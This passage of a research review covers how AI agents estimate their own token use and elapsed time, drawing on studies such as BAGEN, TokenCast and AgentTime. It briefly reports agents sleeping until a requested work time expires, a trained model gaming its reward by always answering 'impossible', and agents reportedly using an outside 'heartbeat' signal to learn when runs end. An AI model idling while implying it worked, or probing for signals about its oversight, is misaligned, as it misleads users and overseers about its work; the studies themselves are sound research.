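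The most doubtful assumption is that the agent will respond well. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents two-step factual questions, a search tool that could fail, and eight actions per question. The models almost always recognised useless results, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models each answered at most 7% of questions. At that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 1 of 284 questions on its own, but when the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

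Zhang and colleagues then stated the budget, added a counter of remaining steps, and warned the agents that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Success rose on all four open-weight models they tested this way, for example from 21% to 33% on Qwen2.5-7B. But when the search tool kept failing, the three smaller models gave most of their answers on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made roughly twice as many tool calls, with no gain in success. The counter and warning reduced overruns, but the models still used whatever budget they had. Adding a price for each call didn't change this in the smaller models. Larger models did somewhat better, and Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without prompting.

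Alternatively, the harness can decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues had the harness force an answer after five consecutive results that the agent judged useless. This raised every model's success on a failing source. Combining this rule with the counter worked at least about as well as either method alone, which suggests that a counter can be useful without being a sufficient stopping rule.

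Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, go further and leave the decision to stop an attempt to a small predictor outside the agent. From the agent's history *h*, it estimates the expected improvement over a reference score *r*, such as the best result so far:

*g*(*h*, *r*) = E[max(*Y* − *r*, 0) | *h*]

Here *Y* is the score the agent could reach by completing the attempt. The harness ends the attempt when *g* falls to or below a preset threshold. In replays of recorded runs, this rule generally used fewer tokens than the alternatives for the same quality. But it needs scored examples and a separate predictor for each combination of model and environment, so it suits repeated tasks better than one-off work.

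To test whether agents respond well to counters, researchers should run the same tasks with and without a counter, vary the limit, and check whether agents stop when further work has little value. Success rates alone can miss the difference, because an agent that always waits for the deadline may answer as many questions correctly as one that stops for good reason.

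## Estimating one's own token use and remaining work

Counters can't show how many tokens a task will take, and three studies from 2026 measured how well agents estimate this. The agents' estimates are somewhat correlated with their actual use but are usually too low. Once a run is under way, a simple statistical forecaster trained on past runs is more accurate than the agents.

### Predicting the cost before starting

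In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (April 2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would need to fix each of 500 bugs. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source software. Each model could explore the code and run the existing tests, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The researchers then compared each model's estimates with the tokens it used when it tried to fix the same bugs.

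The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation between bugs (0.39 squared). For input tokens the highest correlation was 0.38, from Kimi K2, and most models predicted input less well than output. Correlations this size might help an operator pick out jobs likely to be expensive, but they are too weak for setting a budget on a single job.

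Every model tended to predict too few tokens. The error was worst for input, where predictions stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached millions of tokens. This may be partly because an agent rereads its growing context at each step. In the invented run, the model reads 3.52 million tokens over 40 steps. A model that expected to finish in 20 steps would predict 960,000. Halving the number of steps halves the predicted output but cuts the predicted input by almost three-quarters.

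The prompt included a human-written worked example that ended in an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens. Bai and colleagues removed it to check whether it was lowering the models' estimates. Most models then failed to follow the instructions consistently. For the two that still did, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21 and the underestimates got worse. The example therefore wasn't causing the low estimates, and it may have made them somewhat more accurate by showing the models roughly how many tokens such a task uses.

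Predicting also uses tokens. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens on its predictions as on the tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 used 32% as many. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on predicting as on doing the work, but didn't get the best correlations. An agent that went on to fix the bug could reuse what it had read while estimating, so the real overhead would probably be smaller.

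Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same agent can use different numbers of tokens on the same task. Across four runs on one bug, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Human ratings of difficulty don't reliably predict token use either. Experts estimated how long each bug would take a professional developer to fix, and 11% of the bugs rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average bug rated at under 15 minutes.

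The correlations rose with each generation of Sonnet, and the newest Claude model in this study was Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

### Estimating at every turn

An estimate made before the start can't draw on anything the agent learns along the way. *BAGEN*, from June 2026, measures estimates throughout a run:

1. An agent attempts a task with no budget imposed on it, and the researchers record every turn, its cost and the final outcome.
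2. They show the same model the record up to a given turn, together with the tokens used in each turn so far and a total limit.
3. The model answers with an interval for the tokens it still needs, or with "impossible" if it thinks it can't finish within the limit.
4. The researchers compare the answer with what the run went on to use.

They repeat this for every turn except the last, so a run of 20 turns yields 19 estimates. Because SWE-bench runs are so long, they sample 512 points per model there instead. Asking afterwards keeps the tokens used for estimating out of the total. It also means that the estimates never influence the run, so the method can't test whether making them helps an agent work better.

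In *BAGEN*, the model already has the usage figures and the limit, which is close to having a counter. *BAGEN* therefore tests how well the model estimates how much more it will need.

For runs that succeeded, the score for an interval from *L* to *H*, when the run actually needed *R* more tokens, is

*S* = max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*) if *L* ≤ *R* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise

An answer of "impossible" on a successful run also scores 0. Suppose an agent in fact needs 20,000 more tokens:

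| Answer | Contains 20,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 to 24,000 | Yes | 1 − 6,000/20,000 = 0.7 |
| 10,000 to 28,000 | Yes | 1 − 18,000/20,000 = 0.1 |
| 12,000 to 19,000 | No | 0 |
| "Impossible" | – | 0 |

An agent can score higher under this formula by giving an interval narrower than its real uncertainty. Suppose it knows that the rest of its task is equally likely to take any amount from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. If it gives the whole range, it is always right but scores only 0.31 on average. If it gives 13,000 to 20,000, it is wrong three times in ten but averages 0.40. The agent is told to make the interval as tight as possible while still containing the true figure, but is not given a confidence level. A low hit rate (the share of intervals that contain the true figure) can therefore result from the wording of the prompt as well as from poor judgement.

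### How five models did

The researchers tested five models in four environments. Besides SWE-bench, they used Search-R1, a set of factual questions that require searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes that the player can't pull back, with a limit of 2,500. The fourth, Warehouse, simulates a supply business with limits on spending, time and storage space. The hit rates cover only successful cases:

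| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Only one of the 20 combinations gets above half, and no model is best everywhere. The models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so they may be capable of better. The average scores in *BAGEN* are harder to interpret than the hit rates. Gemini averages 0.313 on Sokoban although only 8.8% of its intervals hit, which is impossible under the formula if both figures cover the same cases.

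In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated how much they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Opus and Sonnet came closest to an even balance. Within a given environment, weaker models were more optimistic, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. Another possible cause is that models plan for the usual case. A few runs are far longer than the rest, so a model that always predicted the most common amount would guess too low more often than too high.

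*BAGEN* reports that skill at a task is only weakly related to skill at estimating it, with a correlation of about 0.35. The paper describes this number inconsistently, once as the correlation between task success and hit rate, and once as the correlation between task success and the judgement of whether the task is feasible. It also mentions 20 combinations, but Warehouse has no success rate, which leaves 15. The correlation across those 15, calculated from the published success and hit rates, is about 0.44. It is close to zero without Qwen3-235B, which does badly on both. The claim that the two skills are separate holds among the four stronger models, but 12 data points are too few to establish much.

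### Recognising a failing run

Agents are also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their judgement changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On the first turn in Warehouse, where half the cases were impossible, both Claude models got exactly the score an agent would get by always answering "feasible".

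This delay is partly due to how the researchers label the answers. They count "feasible" as wrong whenever the recorded run went on to fail, even though a second attempt from the same point might have succeeded. An agent with a 60% chance of success is right to continue, but its "feasible" answer will be marked wrong in four cases out of ten. Labeling can't explain the whole delay, since an agent near the end of a failing run usually has plenty of evidence that it will fail.

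Bai and colleagues compared 230 bugs that all eight models fixed with 100 that none of them did. Models generally used more tokens on the second group, with an increase of less than half a million for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. Among runs on the same bug, those that used more tokens contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. An agent could in principle notice such repetition in its own history and treat it as a warning.

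Late alarms can still save tokens. In *BAGEN*, the researchers worked out what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible":

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs, all environments | Tokens saved on failed runs, SWE-bench only | False alarms, all environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 19.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 50.7% | 2.8% |
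| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 45.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 29.1% | 2.2% |

A false alarm is an estimate of "impossible" made during a run that later succeeded. Across the models, stopping early would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The overall savings depend heavily on Warehouse, where the researchers created artificial failures by pairing recorded runs with cash targets or limits that those runs hadn't met. GPT-5.2 would have saved 91% of the budget on failed Warehouse runs, with a false alarm rate of 14%, but nothing on Search-R1. The SWE-bench column is a better guide to ordinary agent work. Savings there range from 7% to 51%, and no model raised a false alarm at any of its 512 sampled points. Each of these figures is based on only 18 to 40 failed runs.

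Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how much a success is worth compared with the tokens. At the prices in the invented run, stopping a hopeless repair halfway saves about a dollar. If the operator would have paid $50 for a successful repair, losing one to a false alarm cancels out the savings from stopping about 50 hopeless ones.

### Training a model to estimate or to control its length

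The researchers also trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate its needs on an easier version of Sokoban. They first trained it on 794 examples with correct answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward narrow intervals that contained the true figure.

The first stage raised the model's accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only the right format for its answers. The starting accuracy partly supports this. Half the test cases were feasible, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, and bad guessing alone can't explain a score of 25.5%. But the model could also have learned from the examples which puzzle positions are lost, which would be a new ability.

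Intervals improved less. The hit rate rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages, and the midpoint of the typical interval was still 28% away from the true figure. The same model reached 57% on Search-R1 and 78.5% for spending in Warehouse, so 47% isn't a general ceiling, although the abstract of *BAGEN* calls it a cap. Even on Sokoban, training on intervals that extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true figure produced hit rates of about 90% or more, but an interval that wide is nearly useless when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens.

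Reinforcement learning without the first stage failed. In two versions, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned a small reward in half the cases. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on another. The Qwen model with a 57% hit rate on Search-R1 had a 0% hit rate on Sokoban. The training seems to have taught the models what resources a particular kind of task usually requires, rather than a general ability to estimate their own resource use.

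A developer can also train a model to fit its output to a given length, so that it doesn't have to predict the length. If the prompt contains only a target, such as 2,000 tokens, the model has to keep some track of how much it has written, so success is evidence that it can estimate its own use. If software inserts a marker with the remaining budget every few hundred tokens, the model only has to respond to the marker, and success is evidence that it can use a counter.

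Both skills apply only to text the model writes. In the hypothetical run, tools return three-quarters of the new tokens, and writing more concisely won't shorten tool output such as a test log.

### Forecasts from outside the agent

The harness could produce the estimate instead. In *TokenCast* (September 2026), Ouyang, Yue and colleagues compared agents' own estimates with those of an outside forecaster. They recorded 11,712 runs of six models on 240 tasks and trained a set of decision-tree models on some of the tasks to predict token use on the others.

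The forecaster is built around the cost of rereading. It describes any stretch of a run by three numbers: the number of model calls *n*, the growth in context *g*, and a remainder *b*. If the stretch begins with a context of *L* tokens, its total cost is *nL* + *b*. When stretch B follows stretch A, the two combine as

(*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>, *g*<sub>A</sub> + *g*<sub>B</sub>, *b*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>B</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*g*<sub>A</sub>)

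The last term, *n*<sub>B</sub>*g*<sub>A</sub>, is the number of tokens added by rereading A's text in each of B's calls. If an agent opens a 20,000-token log file and then makes ten more calls, the file adds 200,000 tokens to what those calls read. An agent that counts the file only once, as 20,000 tokens, will greatly underestimate its token use.

For comparison, the researchers asked each agent for its own estimate, once before the run, after it had explored the workspace, and again after completed calls. They also included a baseline that always guesses the median from earlier tasks. These are the average errors on SWE-bench Verified for four of the models, in thousands of tokens:

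| Model | Before the run: forecaster | Before the run: agent | Before the run: median | During the run: forecaster | During the run: agent | During the run: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 152 | 179 | 80 | 126 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 151 | 139 | 171 | 89 | 122 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 | 164 | 193 | 70 | 132 | 151 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 192 | 221 | 284 | 124 | 173 | 198 |

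Before the run, the agent's estimate was more accurate than the forecaster's in 13 of 24 comparisons across all six models and four sets of tasks. During the run, the forecaster was more accurate in all 24. GPT-5.4's estimates of how many more tokens it would need were off by 126,000 on average, when the average amount remaining was 286,000. That is only 3% better than guessing the median every time.

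The forecaster's most important signals during a run included the size of the last input, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls since the agent last made progress. An agent can find the last two in its own context, and a counter could supply the first. But the agent lacks a large set of comparable runs that shows how much work usually follows signals like these.

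For the same reason, the forecaster does badly on unfamiliar work. When Ouyang and colleagues tested it on kinds of task it hadn't trained on, its errors during the run were 47% larger than the agents' own. After it trained on ten tasks of the new kind, its errors were 9% smaller than the agents', and after 20 tasks they were 15% smaller. The forecaster is therefore the better choice for an operator who runs the same sort of job every day, while for a one-off job the agent's own estimate may be the best available.

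The agents' ranges were also too narrow. The researchers asked for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. Before the run, the agents' ranges contained it 53% of the time and the forecaster's 82%. During the run, the figures were 77% and 91%. The forecaster had an advantage because the researchers had adjusted its ranges using earlier results but had not adjusted the agents'. An operator could probably improve an agent's ranges in the same way, by checking how often past ranges contained the true figure and widening new ones to match.

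The forecaster makes no extra model calls, and its updates take about 33 milliseconds in total over a SWE-bench run. In a replay of recorded GPT-5.4 runs, a stopping rule based on its forecasts used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. The replay doesn't show how many of those runs fixed the bug.

In Warehouse, *BAGEN* compared the agents' estimates with a simple rule that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. If an agent has spent $30,000 in three turns out of twelve, the rule predicts another $90,000. The agents usually predicted storage space better than the rule did, especially early in a run, but the rule often did about as well on money.

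### Reading the estimate from the model's internals

A model might have better information about its progress than it states. Merzouk and colleagues' probes covered only single replies, not an agent's whole run.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this indirectly by adapting two existing methods, TRAIL and EGTP, to whole tasks. Both were designed to predict the length of one reply from internal states. With Qwen3.8-27B, they could read the agent's own states because its weights are open. During SWE-bench runs, the two methods were off by an average of 176,000 and 171,000 tokens, about the same as the agent's stated estimates, which were off by 173,000. The outside forecaster was off by 124,000. The two methods and the stated estimates were also close within a single call. Partway through, Qwen's stated estimate of the call's total was off by 109 tokens, compared with 120 and 116 for the two methods.

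These results give no evidence that the agent's internal states held more information than its stated estimates, but the test was weak because the adapted methods used only the model's last layer. Some earlier studies of single replies found useful signals in the middle layers. A stronger test would train probes on every layer throughout many long runs and check whether they predict the remaining need better than a forecaster that uses only the harness's records.

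## Judging elapsed time and working for a set time

Time is harder for an agent to judge than tokens, because the text it reads doesn't show how long that text took to arrive. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models can work out durations from timestamps and, more roughly, from the length of a text. Without timestamps, their estimates get much worse. One recent agent can work for a requested time quite accurately, but it has a clock to check.

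### Why time is harder than tokens

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, express the link between tokens and time as

*T* = *Vn*

where *n* tokens take *T* seconds at *V* seconds per token. A model that knew *V* could convert one into the other. It usually doesn't know *V*, and *V* keeps changing.

For text that the model writes, *V* depends on the hardware and the connection, even when the prompt is identical. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's server with network delay, or 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Some providers also offer the same model at more than one speed.

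*V* is almost meaningless for text that the model receives, because a user can think for ten minutes and type one line, or paste in a long document in a second. Tools vary just as much. In the invented run, the first 40 steps took 32 minutes, an average of 48 seconds each. An agent that assumed the slow test took about as long as any other step would estimate the elapsed time after the test at 34 minutes, when it was actually 78.

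The model can't make up for this by sensing how long a tool takes, because it doesn't run while the tool is working and receives only text when the harness calls it again.

### Text length as a clue to time

Wang and colleagues proposed that models treat tokens as units of time and infer elapsed time from the amount and order of text. They called this the Token-Time Hypothesis and tested it on open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

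In their first experiment, a model saw two replies of very different lengths to the same question and had to pick the one that had taken longer to generate. There were 300 such pairs. In some versions the prompt included token counts or timestamps, and in some the timestamps were false, so that the longer reply appeared to have taken less time. The correct answer was then the one that matched the timestamps. The percentages of correct answers were:

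| Information in the prompt | Small models (7–8B) | Large models (70–72B) | Reasoning models (32–70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 67–80% | 84–91% | 88–92% |
| Token counts | 93–99% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Timestamps that agree with length | 77–81% | 93–97% | 99% |
| Timestamps that contradict length | 27–48% | 74–83% | 98–99% |
| Contradictory timestamps and token counts | 13–16% | 40–49% | 94–99% |

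The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that models can perceive the passage of time by connecting tokens to it. The models compared two texts written by other models, and in the text-only prompt they were told that both texts were generated at the same speed. A model could answer correctly without any sense of time if it knew that longer texts take longer to write.

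The bottom row matters more for agents. When the prompt contained both a clock reading and a token count, the models without reasoning training mostly went by the token count, even though they could read the answer directly from the timestamps. A weaker model could make the same mistake in a harness that stamps every message with the time.

The second experiment added a plea for speed, such as "I'm in a big hurry right now", to 2,017 test questions. Replies were, on average, 10.6% shorter on common-sense questions, 8.4% shorter on school maths and 5.5% shorter on hard science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets and rose by up to about four percentage points on the hardest. Wang and colleagues call this "temporal empathy", but they also offer a simpler explanation, which is that "quick" and "brief" have similar meanings, so asking for a quick reply may produce a brief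 one. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having a model choose between writing a long answer immediately and calling a slow tool that returns one word, since a model that tracked time would write the long answer.

The third experiment was a game called BombRush, in which a model moves through an 8-by-8 grid to find a bomb before it explodes. Each token of reasoning uses up a fraction of the 300 simulated seconds available. Two of the four models, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, wrote less per step as the time ran down. They didn't do this in a version where the target was a treasure and there was no time limit, so the change probably wasn't just because the search gets easier near the target. Qwen2.5-72B, whose reasoning was already short, hardly changed.

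The basic version of the game put little time pressure on the models. At the published conversion rates, a model that reasoned at its usual length would use only about 200 to 250 seconds before it reached the 20-step limit. In a harder version, with a moving bomb and 30 steps, between 10% and 30% of games ended because time ran out. Because the models could see the remaining seconds at every step, BombRush tests how they respond to a counter and can't show whether they notice time passing without one.

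### Estimating seconds and minutes

Garikaparthi asked models how long they would take on 68 short tasks, from writing a "hello world" program to building a text-matching engine. Most of the tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Their estimates rose somewhat with the actual durations, with correlations of 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o. Two small open-weight models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, usually guessed too low, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual durations.

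Garikaparthi attributes the high estimates to training text, which contains a lot about how long tasks take people but very little about how long they take a particular model on a particular server. Results at different reasoning settings fit this explanation. GPT-5's typical estimate was about 8 to 9 times too high at the lowest settings and 3.8 times too high at the highest, mainly because the model took longer, which brought the actual time closer to its estimate. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B produced three to five times as many tokens, but its estimates didn't rise enough to match.

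The models' estimates after the task, made without timestamps, were no better. GPT-4o estimated an average of 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. GPT-5 was closer, estimating 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs, because the durations often differed by a factor of two to four. He then selected 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder was faster, and GPT-5 got only 2 right. He takes this as evidence that the model judges duration by how difficult a task seems. He may be right, but the evidence is weak. Some of the pairs differ by a fraction of a second, and the other three models got about half right. If all four models had been guessing, there would be about a one in eight chance that at least one got 2 or fewer right.

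Agents that used tools made large errors in both directions when estimating how long jobs took. GPT-5 finished six multi-step jobs in 41 to 75 seconds each, after predicting they would take 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o ran for about ten minutes on each of four of the same jobs, and three of its four forecasts were too low. A time limit probably ended these runs, since all four lasted between 609 and 616 seconds. When asked afterwards how long the jobs had taken, GPT-4o gave figures such as 30 seconds. Forecasts near a typical human duration are too high when the agent works quickly and too low when it gets stuck.

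After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one of its estimates had been, the model's average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. The later tasks were different, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Working for a requested time

The largest test so far is *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026), which collected 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, office work on a computer and machine-learning research. It tested how well agents could work for a requested duration, forecast how long a task would take, and estimate afterwards how long it took. The agents were Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort.

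The researchers added an instruction to work on the task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, and the longest request for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Across all tasks, requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Agents could work past the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended runs at twice the longest request for that task. A timer outside the agent's reach recorded how long it worked.

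| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Too late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical deviation | 2.86 times | 1.77 times | 1.18 times |
| Within-task slope | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The typical deviation is a geometric mean, so running for half or twice the requested time counts as a factor of two either way. With a slope of *b*, an agent given a request *k* times as long runs about *k*<sup>*b*</sup> times as long. A slope of 1 means runtime rises in proportion to the request, and a slope of 0 means the request makes no difference. The slope comes from comparing runs of the same task, because the longer requests went to harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Without this correction, Fable's slope would be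 0.59, and it would seem to follow requests much better than it does.

Fable mostly works for as long as the task needs, rather than for the time requested. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after less than a third of the requested time. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

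Astra's 63% understates how well it followed instructions. Most of its misses were small overruns on short requests. The 5% margin on a 75-second request is less than 4 seconds, so an answer after 83 seconds counts as late. An instruction to work for a "full" period also suggests a minimum, and Astra worked for at least 95% of the requested time in 97% of runs, compared with 87% for Sol and 45% for Fable.

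Sol and Astra used the same harness, so the gap between them comes from the models. Fable used a different one, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Fable's slope rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and Astra's fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Codex seems to help a little, but the difference between the models is more than four times as large as the difference between the harnesses. The swapped runs went through a different provider, which could have changed their speed. When the researchers repeated some of Fable's runs through that provider without changing the harness, the slope moved by only 0.06.

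All of these agents could check the time. Most had a command line, and the researchers gave them a clock to call for the exam questions, where they had no other tools. Astra's results are therefore evidence that it uses a clock well. Fable also had a clock but missed the deadline in the harness-swap test. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes before checking the time. It then said it was checking the clock to pace itself, and it answered after 15 minutes. A counter that the harness wrote into the context wouldn't have helped during those ten minutes unless the harness could interrupt the reasoning to update it.

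Each agent did each task only once per requested duration, so the result for any single task is partly due to chance. The study also used only one wording of the instruction, and just four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours.

### Using the time or waiting it out

An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs whose transcripts they could classify. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, though the rechecking may or may not have been useful.

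The 14 sleeping runs are 9% of those reviewed, but the share is higher on tasks that give the agent more freedom. Of Astra's 49 on-time runs on agentic tasks (everything except the exam questions), it slept in 14, rechecked in 24 and was still working near the end in 11. Sol slept in 3 of 13. Fable was still working in all four of its on-time runs, but four is too few to conclude much. On an exam question, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds, had its answer after about 20, and then kept calling the clock until the time had passed.

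Sleeping until the time is up is idling, but the instruction encourages it. An agent that has done all it can before then has to return early against instructions, find more to do, or wait. Sleeping uses far fewer tokens than pointless rewording. It becomes a problem if the user believes the agent spent the hour working, and the study didn't measure whether agents disclosed the wait. The researchers don't treat sleeping or returning early as evidence that an agent is trying to evade monitoring.

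Extra time often had little value. For 62% to 64% of tasks, depending on the agent, the score was the same at the longest request as at the shortest. It improved for only 23% to 25%, even though Astra worked about 12 times as long. But on one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Working for a requested time is therefore a separate skill from stopping at a sensible point, and an agent that stops once further work has no value will do badly at following requested times. A user who wants the agent to stop at a sensible point would do better to set a maximum time and say that finishing early is fine.

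### Forecasting a run

To test forecasting, the researchers asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it. In a separate session, they gave it the task without requesting a duration or setting a time limit.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual runtime | 13 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
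| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Average ratio of forecast to runtime | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |

The agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual runtimes, rather than staying at 15 minutes for every task. Sol's main error was a consistent overestimate, which an operator could correct by dividing its forecasts by three. Dividing Fable's or Astra's forecasts by their average ratio would help much less, because most of their error varies from task to task.

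Astra was typically off by a factor of 2.9 when it forecast a runtime, and by a factor of 1.18 when it was asked to work for a set time. Much of the difference arises because an agent can check a clock and adjust while working to a requested time, but must make a forecast before the work starts.

Older agents did worse in the researchers' preliminary studies. When asked to rebuild programs from scratch, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast around an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus's runs happened to average 85 minutes, which made it look well calibrated. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too high. In a later study, giving agents documentation and a chance to try out the program didn't make their forecasts more accurate, and it made Sol's longer.

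### Looking back with and without timestamps

Estimating how long a finished run took should be easier, since the work is already in the transcript. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this on 23 tasks that each agent had completed with no requested duration. They asked each agent how long its run had taken, twice in each of five conditions:

- The agent continued its finished session with its usual tools and one that gave the elapsed time.
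- It continued the session with its usual tools only.
- It continued the session with all tools switched off.
- The model received a rebuilt transcript of the run, with no tools.
- The model received the rebuilt transcript without timestamps or other explicit time cues.

Estimates were almost exact with the elapsed-time tool and changed little across the next three conditions, so the agents didn't need a tool as long as they had the transcript. Without the time cues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38. Astra's error grew 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to a factor of about 2.6.

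The agents were therefore reading the time from the many clues in a transcript, such as file listings with dates, build logs, and test reports that end with a line like "Finished in 2.34s". Every log the researchers examined contained some of these clues, and many agents searched their own transcripts for them. A model given only a rebuilt transcript did about as well as the continued session, which suggests that the session held no extra record of how long the work had taken or how long it had felt.

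The version of the test without time cues also left out the model's encrypted reasoning, so part of the decline could come from losing information about how much the model had thought. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from exam questions. The paper's introduction describes these as short questions padded to a requested time, but according to its methods section, the runs had no requested duration. The discrepancy matters because waiting leaves almost no trace in the text, which would make the length of padded runs especially hard to judge.

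With the exam questions excluded, the agents' estimates without time cues were typically off by a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. These estimates were still informative, since the rest of the transcript shows how many steps the agent took and what kind of commands it ran. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, slightly better than the agents' own estimates, at 0.86 and 0.48.

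Astra also seemed to recognise when it lacked time cues. In 29 of its 46 answers without them, it gave no number until the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Fable did this 8 times and Sol never did, although Sol's estimates were the worst. An agent that declines to guess is more useful to an operator than one that is confidently wrong by a factor of five, because declining shows the operator that the agent needs a clock.

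Agents may also look for timing information outside their transcripts. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a September 2026 investigation into agents, believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs, that reportedly used an outside "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end. This is one reason they regard control over time as a safety concern as well as a useful skill.

### Why time forecasts are too high and token forecasts too low

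Agents usually underestimated how much they would use in *BAGEN* and in Bai and colleagues' study, while all three agents in *AgentTime* usually overestimated the time. Differences in method probably explain part of this contrast, but the two kinds of estimate may also really differ.

The timing of the question doesn't explain much. *BAGEN* mostly asked for estimates during a run, and *AgentTime* asked before it. But a pilot study in *BAGEN* asked for a single figure at the start, and those estimates were usually too low as well. Bai and colleagues also asked before the agent began its repair.

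The limits in the prompt may have mattered more. In two of *BAGEN*'s environments, the model had a tight token cap and could answer "impossible". A model that expected to exceed the cap had a reason to give that answer instead of a high interval, which would leave fewer overestimates in the data. *AgentTime* set no limit. The limits can't be the whole explanation, because Bai and colleagues got low estimates without an "impossible" option.

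Short tasks and coarse units could push time forecasts upward. *AgentTime* asked for forecasts in minutes, but some of its exam questions took less than one. An agent that rounds 30 seconds up to a minute overestimates by a factor of two. In a preliminary study with Fable 5 and Sol, forecasts were closer to the actual runtimes for longer tasks. In Garikaparthi's study, GPT-4o's forecasts for its ten-minute runs were mostly too low. Repeating *AgentTime* with only long tasks might shrink the overestimate or even reverse it.

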